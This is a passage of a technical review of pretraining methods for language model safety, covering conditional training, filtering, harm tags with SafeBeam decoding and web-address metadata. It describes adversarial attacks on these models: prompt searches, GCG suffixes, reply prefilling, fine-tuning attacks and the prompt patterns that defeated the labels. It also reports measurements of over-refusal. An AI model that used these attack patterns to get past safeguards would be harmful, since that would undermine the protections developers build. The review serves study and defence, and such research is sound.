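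Conditional training lowered the mean toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, the largest reduction of any method. It also had the lowest mean score for personal information. On code style, filtering had the lowest mean and conditional training the second lowest. Filtering came second on the other two tasks. Unlikelihood training cut toxicity substantially but only slightly changed the scores for personal information and code style. The two regression methods did only slightly better than ordinary training. The same scorers that labelled the training text produced all of these scores.

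A large relative reduction can still leave a lot of flagged text. The conditionally trained model for personal information produced 0.0013 matches per character, or about one every 770 characters. The longest samples were 128 tokens, or roughly 550 characters of English, so they contained about 0.7 matches on average. Many of these were probably harmless, because the scorer counts any name of a person, place or organisation. The sampling method may also have contributed, because only the first sentence had a good token to keep names out.

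For conditional training and filtering, the scores fell throughout training and showed no clear sign of levelling off, so Korbak and colleagues infer that more training text would lower them further. The toxicity score probably had room to fall. Every sentence labelled good scored 0.00056 or less, so a model that had learned the label perfectly and kept to it for the whole text should average about that or lower, but the measured score was 0.0011. However, 3.32 billion tokens was already the compute-optimal amount for a model of this size, according to the scaling laws the researchers followed. A developer with more computing power would normally enlarge the model as well, and the researchers tested only one size.

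### The average over adversarial prompts

The methods ranked mostly the same with adversarial prompts as without them, though a method that lowers one rate need not lower the other. After ten rounds of the search, conditional training's pool average was up to ten times lower than ordinary training's on toxicity and personal information. Filtering was also among the most robust methods. Every method that used the scorer was significantly more robust than ordinary training on every task, except unlikelihood training on personal information.

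The pool averages were still rising after the tenth round, so Korbak and colleagues conclude that an adversary who can only send prompts and read replies could exploit every one of these models. The factor of ten could grow or shrink in a longer search, and it applies only to an adversary who can't write control tokens.

### The most effective prompts

The pool average includes many prompts that barely worked. Korbak and colleagues also list the three most effective prompts against each of several models, with the average score of the replies:

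| Task | Ordinary training | Conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.16, 0.16, 0.15 |
| Personal information | 0.036, 0.022, 0.020 | 0.058, 0.058, 0.054 |
| Code style | 0.41, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.71, 0.37, 0.34 |

With adversarial prompts, conditional training still reduced the toxicity score sixfold, compared with 13-fold without a prompt. The best prompt raised the ordinary model's score to 68 times its unprompted value and the conditionally trained model's to about 145 times. Part of that difference arises because the ordinary model had almost reached the maximum score of 1. If the conditionally trained model's average score of 0.16 means that 16% of its replies are toxic, an attacker who samples ten replies has an 83% chance of getting at least one toxic reply.

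The three prompts that worked best on the ordinary model are complete insults. The three that worked best on the conditionally trained model all stop partway through a sentence, two of them in the middle of an insult. This fits the idea that a label has less effect inside a sentence that the adversary has begun, but three similar prompts are weak evidence.

On personal information, the conditionally trained model's three worst prompts score higher than the ordinary model's. Each is a list of five numbered placeholder email addresses. A score of 0.058 is one match every 17 characters, about the length of another such address and a comma, so the replies must have consisted almost entirely of more addresses. These are obviously invented, so they don't compromise anyone's privacy. The search against the ordinary model found different prompts, mainly short cues for private details. An ordinary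 model would probably continue a list of email addresses just as readily, in which case the search failed to try that format on it.

Much the same seems to have happened with code style. The prompt that scored 0.71 is a line of ten assignments joined by semicolons, with no spaces. Each statement is four characters long and breaks about three style rules, because it lacks spaces around the equals sign and after the semicolon and shares a line with other statements. That comes to about 0.75 violations per character. The code score covers the prompt as well as the reply, so an average of 0.71 means the model kept writing in nearly the same style. Again, an ordinary model would probably do the same. The remaining prompts have similar scores under both kinds of training.

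The listed prompts show that a good label can fail almost completely when a prompt sets up a strong, repetitive pattern. On both personal information and code style, the replies came close to the highest score the prompt's format allowed. However, these prompts don't establish that conditional training made a model less robust.

Korbak and colleagues also plot the best prompt's score averaged over ten separate trials. This average compares training methods more fairly than the listed examples do, because one lucky trial could determine those. However, an attacker needs only one lucky trial and can share the resulting prompt. The paper's headline claim of a reduction by up to an order of magnitude with an adversarially chosen prompt is accurate for the average prompt in the pool. For the worst listed prompts, the reduction is sixfold on toxicity and zero on the other two tasks.

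### Why unlikelihood training did so well and so badly

Unlikelihood training was the most robust method on toxicity by a wide margin and the least robust on personal information. The most effective adversarial prompt against the model trained this way on toxicity scored only 0.008, lower than the ordinary model's average with no prompt.

The search was probably weak against this model, because it was only about 8% more likely to pick an example prompt that scored 0.008 than one that scored zero. But a weak search can't fully explain the model's good results, since the model also did well on the fixed prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*.

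Some of this robustness may have come from damage to the model. Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned each model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The ordinary model scored 89.0, the unlikelihood model 81.9, and a network of the same design with no pretraining 79.9. The unlikelihood model therefore kept only about a fifth of the benefit of pretraining on this task. It also had very low accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. A model that has learned little about hostile or negative language may be hard to prompt into producing it, but is also less useful for recognising it.

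The unlikelihood model for personal information shows no such damage. It scored 89.9 on the film reviews and matched ordinary training on LAMBADA. Its poor robustness may have to do with which tokens become more likely when training lowers the probability of another. Most alternatives to a swear word in an insult are harmless, but the likely alternatives to a digit in a phone number are other digits, so the model writes a different phone number, which the scorer still counts. Similarly, a likely substitute for one surname is another surname. Conditional training avoids this because the model also learns which sentences contain no personal details.

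### What the labels cost

To measure general ability, the researchers estimated how far each model's distribution over text was from GPT-3's. They sampled N = 4,096 texts of up to 64 tokens from the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and calculated

$$\hat D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_n)}{\pi(x_n)},$$

where π is the model being tested, with the good token in front of the text if it was conditionally trained. A lower value is better. For code, a 12-billion-parameter Codex model took GPT-3's place. Conditional training had the lowest divergence of the five methods on toxicity. Filtering had the highest on personal information and code style.

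This measure favours models trained in the ordinary way, as GPT-3 was, and penalises some of the changes that the researchers wanted. GPT-3's texts presumably contain many names and places, so a model that avoids such details gives those texts a low probability and scores worse, even if it is no less capable. Tests with right and wrong answers are easier to interpret.

On LAMBADA, conditional training slightly exceeded ordinary training. The researchers also fine-tuned the models for toxicity and personal information on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. These are the average scores:

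| Training method | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |
| No pretraining | 53.4 | 53.4 |

The gap of 0.7 points between ordinary and conditional training on toxicity is about as large as the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs, and small compared with the 18.7 points that ordinary pretraining added. But conditional training lost 1.7 points on one of the larger tasks, which tests whether one sentence follows from another and where scores varied by only about 0.2 or 0.3 between runs. The researchers chose the fine-tuning settings that suited the ordinary toxicity model and reused them for all the others, which may have slightly favoured ordinary training.

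Reward-weighted regression's score of 58.2 is hard to attribute to its objective, which gave almost full weight to nearly all harmless sentences. On toxicity, both regression methods used a batch size of 1,024 and the other methods used 64, so with the same number of training tokens, the regression models were updated one-sixteenth as many times. On personal information, where all the methods used a batch size of 64, both regression methods did much better. The toxicity comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether weighting by reward harms a model.

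Coding ability suffered more, as measured by HumanEval, which gives a model programming problems and runs its answers against tests. Conditional training did worse than ordinary training on this benchmark, and no better than filtering or the two regression methods. Only filtering matched ordinary training on the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts. Filtering had the highest divergence on code but the best HumanEval result of the five methods, which is another reason not to rely on divergence alone.

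The test format may explain part of conditional training's lower score on HumanEval. The researchers blocked both control tokens after the first good one, which they did not do in the unprompted code test, so the model had to write code in a format it had seldom seen in training. Rerunning HumanEval with the good tokens allowed would show how much the format lowered the score.

Conditional training also made output less diverse. Across 2,048 samples, the entropy of individual tokens, which falls when a model uses a narrower vocabulary, was lower for conditional training and, to a lesser degree, for filtering. Some narrowing is inevitable when a model avoids part of what people write. Output from the other three methods was about as diverse as output from ordinary training, but slightly more repetitive within each text. No method made the output severely repetitive.

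### Labels in larger models

The 2023 models of Korbak and colleagues are tiny by current standards, but an independent experiment from the same month suggests that the toxicity results, at least, are not peculiar to small models. For *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) trained models of 357 million, 1.3 billion and 8.3 billion parameters at NVIDIA. They trained the largest on about 300 billion tokens, some 90 times as many as Korbak and colleagues used.

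Their labels were ordinary English. They cut the training text into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective. In front of most samples that scored 0.5 or more, they put a short instruction or statement marking the text as toxic, and in front of most that scored below 0.1, one marking it as non-toxic. About 65% of samples had no label. To test the models, they took roughly 100,000 openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*, sampled 25 continuations of each, and counted how often at least one was toxic. For the largest models, the results were:

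| Training and sampling | Openings with at least one toxic continuation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35% |
| Toxic samples replaced with non-toxic ones | 28% |
| Labelled training, no label at generation | 30% |
| Labelled training, non-toxic label at generation | 11% |

Most of the improvement came from using the label at generation time. The label cut the rate by more in larger models: about 60% in the smallest, 63% in the middle one and 69.5% in the largest. In the tests without labels, labelled training did not lower average accuracy on five standard benchmarks at the largest size, where it was 65.3% compared with 64.9% for ordinary training.

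The reduction is smaller than the 13-fold one, but the two results use different measures. If every opening were equally difficult, a fall from 35% to 11% over 25 continuations would correspond to a 3.7-fold fall in the rate per continuation. These openings are also harder than an empty prompt, though nobody searched for them with these models in mind, so the experiment falls between an unprompted test and an attack. It shares a weakness with the other 2023 study, which is that Perspective both labelled the text and graded the output.

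The comparison with filtering favors filtering in one respect, because Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced the text they removed instead of repeating what was left. But their filter removed only samples that scored 0.5 or more, while the non-toxic label marked roughly the cleanest third of the corpus. Stricter filters narrowed the gap. In the smallest model, the rate was 29% with a filter at 0.5, 23% with a filter at 0.35, and 15% with the label. A filter at 0.1 would match the label more closely, but Prabhumoye and colleagues avoided such low thresholds because they would have struggled to find enough clean replacement text. Welbl and colleagues did filter at 0.1, without replacement, and kept 57% of their documents.

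Labelling only part of the corpus can substantially reduce the rate of undesirable output. When Prabhumoye and colleagues put the non-toxic label on 3.8% of samples, the rate fell by 51% in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, compared with 64% when they labelled 31% of samples. In the smaller model, the reductions were 27% and 60%, so the number of labels made more difference.

This makes it plausible that partial labelling also worked for Google's PaLM 2 (2023), as Korbak and colleagues report. But *Dolma* (2024), a paper about an open training corpus that also reviews other developers' disclosures, notes that Google used Perspective to identify toxic text without stating how much text it scored at a time or what threshold it used. It adds that Google described the control tokens too briefly for anyone to reproduce the method. PaLM 2 is good evidence that a major developer considered the method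 practical, but weaker evidence of how much it helps, especially against adversarial prompts.

In another test of steering rather than harm, Castillo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to remove the chosen topic from a model's output. The attacker succeeded on 2 of 37 topics against their 3-billion-parameter model, and on 21 of 47 against the older model that they had fine-tuned to follow steering instructions. They also trained a 400-million-parameter version of their model and a conventional model of nearly the same size, using the same data and training recipe. On a scale from 0 to 2, the labelled model's topic score was between 1.25 and 1.50 after various attacks on its input, while the conventional model's best steering method reached at most 0.83. Different training data can't explain that gap, but the labelled model also had a separate channel for its labels.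 The result therefore supports using labels and a separate channel together, but doesn't show how well a single good token in the ordinary text stream would resist the same attacks.

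## Tagging harmful text and decoding away from the tag

A control token has to be in place before the model writes. In *Safety Pretraining*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company DatologyAI instead placed a tag inside harmful training text and, during generation, used the probability the model gave the tag as a warning. They also changed the training text in several other ways, so it is hard to tell how much the tag contributed.

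### The training text

The models had 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as Korbak and colleagues' models, and were trained on educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text. Two classifiers scored each web document for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, and the researchers used the higher score. Using the higher score misses less harmful text but wrongly flags more harmless text.

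For documents that scored 1 to 3, a Llama model wrote new versions that explained the context and the risks. For example, it rewrote a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching as a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Documents that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and gives reasons. The researchers then turned these dialogues into articles, which they call moral education.

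They also put the harm tag at random positions in harmful passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe text. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well. Because the positions are random, a model can predict the tag only by judging whether the passage is harmful. If b(c) is again the model's belief that context c comes from the bad source, a model that fitted this data perfectly would give the tag a probability of about

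$$P(\text{tag}\mid c)\approx 0.05\,b(c).$$

A tag probability of 0.04 would then mean that the model assigns an 80% probability to the text being harmful. The developer can read this estimate from the tag, whereas a control token lets the developer set it.

The absence of tags is also evidence that a text is harmless. In training, a harmful passage goes 50 tokens without a tag only about 8% of the time. If an ideal model were 80% sure that a text was harmful, 50 untagged tokens would by themselves reduce that to about 24%. The tag probability would then be lower for every candidate continuation, but the ranking of candidates of equal length would not change, and the decoding method uses only the ranking.

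### SafeBeam

Beam search keeps several candidate texts at once, extends each with a few likely tokens, and keeps the most likely results. SafeBeam adds a check for harm. To keep k texts, it repeats these steps for each new token:

1. Extend each text with each of several likely next tokens.
2. Run the model on every extended text and read the probability that the tag comes next.
3. Drop the half with the highest tag probabilities.
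4. Keep the k most likely of the rest.

Suppose the search keeps only one text, which so far reads "The dog next door barks all night, so I will". The model's four likeliest next words might be:

| Next word | Probability | Tag probability after it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| poison | 0.40 | 0.040 | Dropped as harmful |
| complain | 0.25 | 0.002 | Kept |
| hurt | 0.15 | 0.030 | Dropped as harmful |
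| move | 0.10 | 0.001 | Dropped as less likely than "complain" |

Ordinary beam search would have continued with "poison".

SafeBeam always drops half the candidates, however harmful they are. If an adversarial prompt makes all four continuations harmful, two of them still pass the check. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, describes a partial remedy. Generation stops if the model writes the tag itself, and the developer can show the user a stock refusal. When every candidate is harmless, SafeBeam drops half of them based on tiny differences in tag probability, so it can easily lose the best continuation. A fixed limit on the tag probability would avoid both problems, but someone would have to choose the limit.

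The check also takes a lot of computation. Sam and colleagues kept ten texts at a time. If the search tries ten next tokens for each, it has to run the model on 100 candidates per added token, compared with ten for ordinary beam search and one for ordinary sampling. Like a control token, SafeBeam protects a model only if its developer controls the sampling.

### Results at each stage

The researchers measured the attack success rate at three stages:

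| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 11% |
| After instruction tuning with safety examples | Near zero | Near zero |
| After further training on mathematics problems | 38.8% | About 8.4% |

The base models received harmful requests rewritten as openings to complete. Models from the other two stages received plain requests from four benchmarks, including HarmBench and AdvBench.

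The middle row shows that two models that look equally safe straight after safety tuning can differ greatly after training on harmless problems, so a test before that training can mislead. The starting rate for the ordinary model may have been higher than "near zero", because the researchers also write that benign fine-tuning nearly quadrupled it, and a rise to 38.8% would then imply a start of about 10%. The HarmBench judge graded the replies, and it did badly on hard cases in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so false alarms could make up a fair share of a rate as low as 8.4%.

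These tests gave every model the same openly harmful requests and used no optimised attacks, so they are among the weaker tests of behaviour under adversarial prompts.

Sam and colleagues later attacked models of this kind with GCG, which uses the model's weights to optimise a suffix added to the request. With ordinary sampling, the attack worked about equally well regardless of when, or whether, the safety data entered pretraining. With SafeBeam, two models that began on safe text alone and received the safety data later were much more robust, but the model that followed the original recipe, with safety data from the start, was not. Standard GCG does not account for the tag, so these results probably overstate the protection against an attacker who knows about SafeBeam.

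*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), from a different group, compared SafeLM, the model released with *Safety Pretraining*, with an ordinary safety-tuned model and a model trained by the paper's own method. That method adds a verdict of safe or unsafe after every hundred words or so of training text. An unsafe verdict ends the text, so the model learns to stop without any special search. Direct harmful requests had success rates near zero against all three models. The model with verdicts was the most robust under GCG and under attacks that write the first words of the model's reply. This is weak evidence about which kind of label is better, because the researchers were testing their own method against a rival with different later training.

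### How much the tag contributed

To find out which changes mattered, the *Safety Pretraining* researchers added them one at a time and measured the attack success rate after the mathematics training:

| Training text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
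| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus the tag and SafeBeam | About 8.4% |

Moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals and 10.2 for the rewritten text, and its relative reduction was also the smallest of the three. These results don't support the paper's claim that moral education produced the largest gain. The order of the changes also matters, because a later change has less left to improve.

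The last step, which combines the tag with SafeBeam, is the largest at 11.6 points. The table has no row for a tagged model with ordinary sampling, which is needed to separate the tag's effect from SafeBeam's.

Most of the reduction probably came from the decoding. In an ideal model, the tag shows that the model believes a text is harmful but gives it no reason to write anything different, except that an absence of tags suggests safe text. The tagged passages also appear to be the original harmful text, which the 20.0% model was trained on only as rewrites, refusals and articles, so adding them could have raised the rate under ordinary sampling. But Sam and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell safe from harmful text more accurately from a model's internal activations if the model had trained with tags from the start. Tagging therefore changes how the model represents harm,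 which may also affect its output.

SafeBeam combines beam search with the harm check. Beam search favours the likeliest reply, and a safety-tuned model's likeliest reply to a harmful request is often a refusal, so beam search alone might lower the rate of harmful output. Sam and colleagues compared SafeBeam with ordinary sampling, and that comparison can't separate the effect of beam search from that of the harm check. The tagged models also saw some tagged examples during instruction tuning, though the researchers report that tagging only at that stage held up much less well. Testing a tagged model with ordinary sampling, plain beam search and SafeBeam would resolve most of this uncertainty.

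### Over-refusal and other costs

To measure over-refusal, the researchers sampled 300 requests from PHTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the replies. They conclude that safety pretraining made the model no less helpful, and perhaps more so. But in the paper's introduction, they mention a modest increase in over-refusal.

In the follow-up, Sam and colleagues gave their models everyday instructions. With ordinary sampling, models that got the safety data early complied slightly more often than those that got it late. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, but the replies they gave were more likely to be helpful. If most of the last 11.6 points also came from SafeBeam, a developer would have to accept some extra refusals to get the lowest attack success rate.

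The changes to the training text had little effect on average accuracy across nine standard benchmarks, which stayed between 42.7% and 43.5%. But most of these benchmarks compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so they can't measure whether SafeBeam makes the model's writing worse.

### The dispute over filtering

In the second row of the ablation, training only on the safest documents raised the attack success rate from 38.8% to 43.8%, which is evidence against trying to make a model safe by deleting harmful text. The researchers attribute the increase to the model not learning how to respond to harmful text it has never seen. The increase is modest. If the benchmarks held about 1,000 requests in total, it would be a little over two standard errors, before allowing for differences between training runs.

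Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found better evidence for a similar idea. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, up to a quarter of the corpus. They reduced toxicity by steering the models' internal activations away from a direction associated with toxic text. These are some of their results on *RealToxicityPrompts*, where Perspective scored toxicity from 0 to 100. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

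| Training text | Steering | Toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Medium | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the toxic data made the model much worse. But under weak steering, the model with toxic data matched the clean model under medium steering and lost less of its ability to predict text. At the strongest useful settings, shown in the last two rows, the two models scored about the same on this test. The model with toxic data had a much larger advantage on Toxigen, a benchmark about hostility towards minority groups, where it scored 16.3 under weak steering, compared with 19.8 for the clean model under strong steering.

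Other methods gave the same general pattern. After training on pairs of better and worse replies, toxicity was 29.7 for the clean model and 13.0 for the model with 10% toxic data. After ordinary instruction tuning, the difference was much smaller, at 28.0 and 25.8 respectively. Adding more than about 10% to 15% toxic text made the results worse again.

Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit to a clearer internal representation of toxicity. They trained simple classifiers on the models' activations, and these detected toxic text more accurately in the model whose training data included 4chan. They reason that steering away from toxicity also damages any unrelated concepts that share its internal direction.

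The evidence about attacks is weaker. The GCG attack succeeded on 80% of 200 harmful requests against the clean model and 82% against the model trained with toxic data. Strong steering cut these rates to 46% and 38.5%, but the 7.5-point difference between them is only about one and a half standard errors.

The same study also tried the plain-English toxicity labels of Prabhumoye and colleagues. These cut toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on Toxigen, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on *RealToxicityPrompts*, a much smaller reduction than Prabhumoye and colleagues reported. The labels were probably added to the clean corpus. If so, the model would have seen few toxic examples to contrast with the rest, and may have learned little from the labels.

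O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of pretraining documents. A model with a milder filter in its final training stage correctly answered 34% of multiple-choice questions about such biology, which were chosen to be hard to guess. The unfiltered model answered 44% correctly, and chance was 25%. Scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

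The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the forbidden subject, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid a safeguard added to an unfiltered model.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. *Safety Pretraining* measured whether a model complies with harmful requests, and Li, Chen and colleagues measured whether it writes toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues measured its knowledge of particular facts. If a model answers a request for a dangerous recipe with an invented one, the compliance test would normally count the answer as a failure, while the knowledge test would count the model's ignorance of the real recipe as a success.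 A model that has learned the recipe but refuses to give it would get the opposite results.

O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference in much the same way. They suspect that filtering is effective against precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not against propensities such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which don't require it. To test the claim about propensities, they attacked the ordinary and filtered models from *Safety Pretraining*. The filtered models were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful replies, and were much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also supports keeping toxic text in general but filtering out particular technical subjects.

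Tagging harmful text doesn't stop a model from learning what the text contains, so it can't replace filtering when the goal is to keep the model from having that knowledge. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was supplied in the prompt.

A model can sometimes learn to refuse questions about a subject it hasn't seen. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removing individual medical tokens from the pretraining data made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions, but removing whole documents made it harder. The suggested reason is that the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text is harder to recognise this way because most of its words also appear in harmless text.

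Even when the aim is to remove knowledge, a filter can miss facts from which a model can work out the answer. Li, Tang and colleagues showed this with small models in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. They treated naming the drug that causes a given injury as harmful, and stating a drug's side effects as harmless. They removed all the harmful statements and kept the side effects. Attackers who wrote the start of the reply still got harmful answers 31% of the time, and benign fine-tuning produced them 43% of the time. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings instead of removing them led to higher rates of harmful answers, 43% and 62%.

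Removing every mention of a harmful side effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%. When the side effects were left in and safety verdicts were added to the training text, the rates were 8% and 2%, and accuracy was 75%. Side effects make up a large part of the knowledge in this artificial world, so deleting them was bound to reduce accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues could remove whole documents on their subject because the rest of the web contained plenty of information about everything else.

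## Labelling text by source or by content

When a scorer labels training text as good or bad, the model learns the scorer's mistakes. A web page's address can serve as a label without a scorer. Researchers have also had a second model describe each passage in far more detail than good or bad. Both kinds of label steer a model, but neither has been fully tested for its effect on undesirable output under adversarial prompts.

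### Web addresses as labels

Researchers at Princeton introduced MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown) in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, every document begins with its source's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org. The loss covers only the document's own tokens, so the model doesn't learn to generate the added domain names, and the sampler doesn't need to block them. For the last 10%, the documents appear without the added domain names.

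The last stage keeps the model usable without an address. A 1.6-billion-parameter model that trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3% on ten benchmarks when tested without them, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training and 56.7% for MeCo. An ordinary model needed 50% more text to reach 56.7%. The main purpose of the method was to make training more efficient, and steering was a by-product.

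Training benefits even when the labels are meaningless. When the researchers replaced each web address with a random string, average accuracy was again 56.7%, so the gain seems to come from grouping documents by source. Random strings might also prevent users from making the model imitate a source by typing its web address, if the developer kept secret which string stood for which source. The researchers didn't test whether such strings steer the output.

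### Toxicity without an adversary

The Princeton researchers measured toxicity with the 2023 protocol for unprompted text, sampling 4,096 texts per model and averaging their Detoxify scores. They gave an ordinary model and the MeCo model either the start token alone or the start token and the address of English Wikipedia. Adding the address lowered toxicity in both models, but more in the MeCo model. The researchers describe the MeCo model's toxicity with the address as several-fold lower than the ordinary model's without it.

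This result is more convincing than the 2023 one in one respect, because Detoxify wasn't used to label the training text, so the MeCo model can't have learned to avoid whatever Detoxify flags. The address also still worked even though the last tenth of training included no addresses.

However, a Wikipedia address changes much more than toxicity. It presumably makes the model write encyclopedia articles, which contain few insults whatever their subject. A developer who wants a story or a conversation can't use that label, whereas a good token leaves the genre fairly open. A source label also applies to any toxic text in the source.

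The test used no adversarial prompts, so it measures only the unprompted rate. There is reason to expect the address to have less effect against adversarial prompts. It appears only once, at the start of a document, and English Wikipedia supplied only about one training document in 390, so the training data can have included very few cases in which a string of insults followed the address. A first check would be to put the address before the fixed prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. A harder test would be to search for new prompts that produce undesirable output with the address in place.

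### When source labels help and when they hurt

Other researchers found the benefits of such labels less general. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages with three kinds of label: the full web address, a quality score from 0 to 5, and a topic and format such as "health" and "knowledge article". They left the label blank for a random 10% of documents instead of ending training with an unlabelled stage.

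Only the addresses made training more efficient. When the benchmark prompts included five solved examples, the model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Without the examples, the two scored almost the same, at 46.9% and 46.7%. The quality score, the closest of the three types of label to a good-or-bad label, didn't improve results with examples and lowered them by about a point without them. Fan and colleagues also trained a model with MeCo's two stages and didn't reproduce its gain, though they used different data and evaluation software.

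Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, offer an explanation for the dependence on prompt length. They trained small models on artificial languages. Each language has five levels of grammar rules with two versions of each level, so there are 32 possible grammars, and a label can specify some or all of the versions used. Half the training sentences came with labels. The researchers then gave the models the start of a sentence without a label and checked whether they completed it grammatically:

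| Label in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Three of five levels | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five levels | 0% | 74% | 83% |

A model that gets the grammar from a label has less need to learn to infer it from the text. Higuchi and colleagues confirmed this by training simple classifiers on the models' activations. After five tokens, the classifiers could partly recover the grammar from a model trained without labels, but did no better than chance on models trained with three or five levels of label. After 50 tokens, the difference had mostly disappeared.

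These are toy languages, but the result is relevant to testing labelled models. Unprompted generation is the shortest prompt possible, so a model that depends on its label may behave oddly when an evaluator leaves the label out. The table gives little support for the idea that a model that is slow to infer its source from the text would be harder for an adversary to mislead, because the models had recovered by 10 to 25 tokens, and many adversarial prompts are longer.

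### Turning the label up

A model that has seen text both with and without labels allows a developer to exaggerate a label's effect. Fan and colleagues run the model twice at each step, once with the label and once with a blank, and sample from

$$P_\gamma(w)\propto P(w\mid c)\left(\frac{P(w\mid c,\text{label})}{P(w\mid c)}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where w is the next token and c is the text so far. With γ at 0, the label has no effect, and with γ at 1, the model uses the label normally. Suppose that a label lowers the probability of an insult from 1% to 0.2%. With γ at 1.5, it falls to about 0.09%, before rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

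The researchers had GPT-4o rate continuations of 50 prompts about health from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. The model trained on topic labels averaged 8.0 with no label, 8.3 with the label used normally and 9.1 with γ at 1.5. An ordinary model given the same label as plain text scored 7.7 with γ at 1.5, so training on labels helped. The quality label gave mixed results. On history prompts with γ at 1.5, the model trained on quality labels scored 6.5, lower than the ordinary model's 7.0.

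The paper didn't test the method on toxicity or against an adversary. The method doubles the computation for each token. It would amplify any difference between labelled and unlabelled predictions, so it would have little effect if an adversarial prompt made the two nearly identical.

### Conditioning and false statements

A source label might also reduce false statements, since some websites are more accurate than others. The main evidence for this is the TruthfulQA score of the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model, which was 38.5% compared with 35.2% for ordinary training. The test used no address, so it concerns the effect of the training and not of a label at generation time. The same paper contains five other comparisons:

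| Model size and web corpus | Ordinary training | MeCo |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million, DCLM | 39.2% | 37.9% |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 35.2% | 38.5% |
| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 36.7% | 38.9% |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 32.0% | 39.5% |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 38.1% | 36.4% |
| 8 billion, DCLM | 35.2% | 35.0% |

MeCo scored higher on all three corpora at 1.6 billion parameters and lower at every other size. With at most 1,000 questions per test, the 3.3-point gap is about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. Only the gap on C4 is clearly larger than chance would explain.

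A worse model can also score higher on TruthfulQA. The ordinary model's score fell from 39.1% to 35.2% between 16 billion and 160 billion training tokens, while its average over all ten benchmarks rose from 48.7% to 55.7%. The model trained with addresses throughout, which performed very poorly without them, scored 41.0%. The questions target misconceptions common on the web, so a model that has learned less from the web may repeat fewer of them.

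Supplying a label at generation time raised both models' scores slightly. With an invented address, www.factcheckfun.com, the MeCo model's score rose from 38.5% to 40.1%, and the ordinary model's rose slightly more, from 35.2% to 37.1%. On this test, training with addresses did not make an address more effective.

The Princeton researchers found a larger effect on everyday knowledge. They asked the MeCo model questions without solved examples and put the web address of either a trivia site or 4chan before each question. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the model answered 60.9% correctly with the trivia address, 53.6% with 4chan and 54.7% with no address. The trivia address therefore accounts for 6.2 points of the 7.3-point gap. It may improve the answers because the model associates it with reliable text, or because it signals that the text is a quiz. The second explanation seems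 at least as likely. When the prompts included five solved examples, which make the format obvious, addresses tailored to each benchmark raised the MeCo model's average by only 0.5 points.

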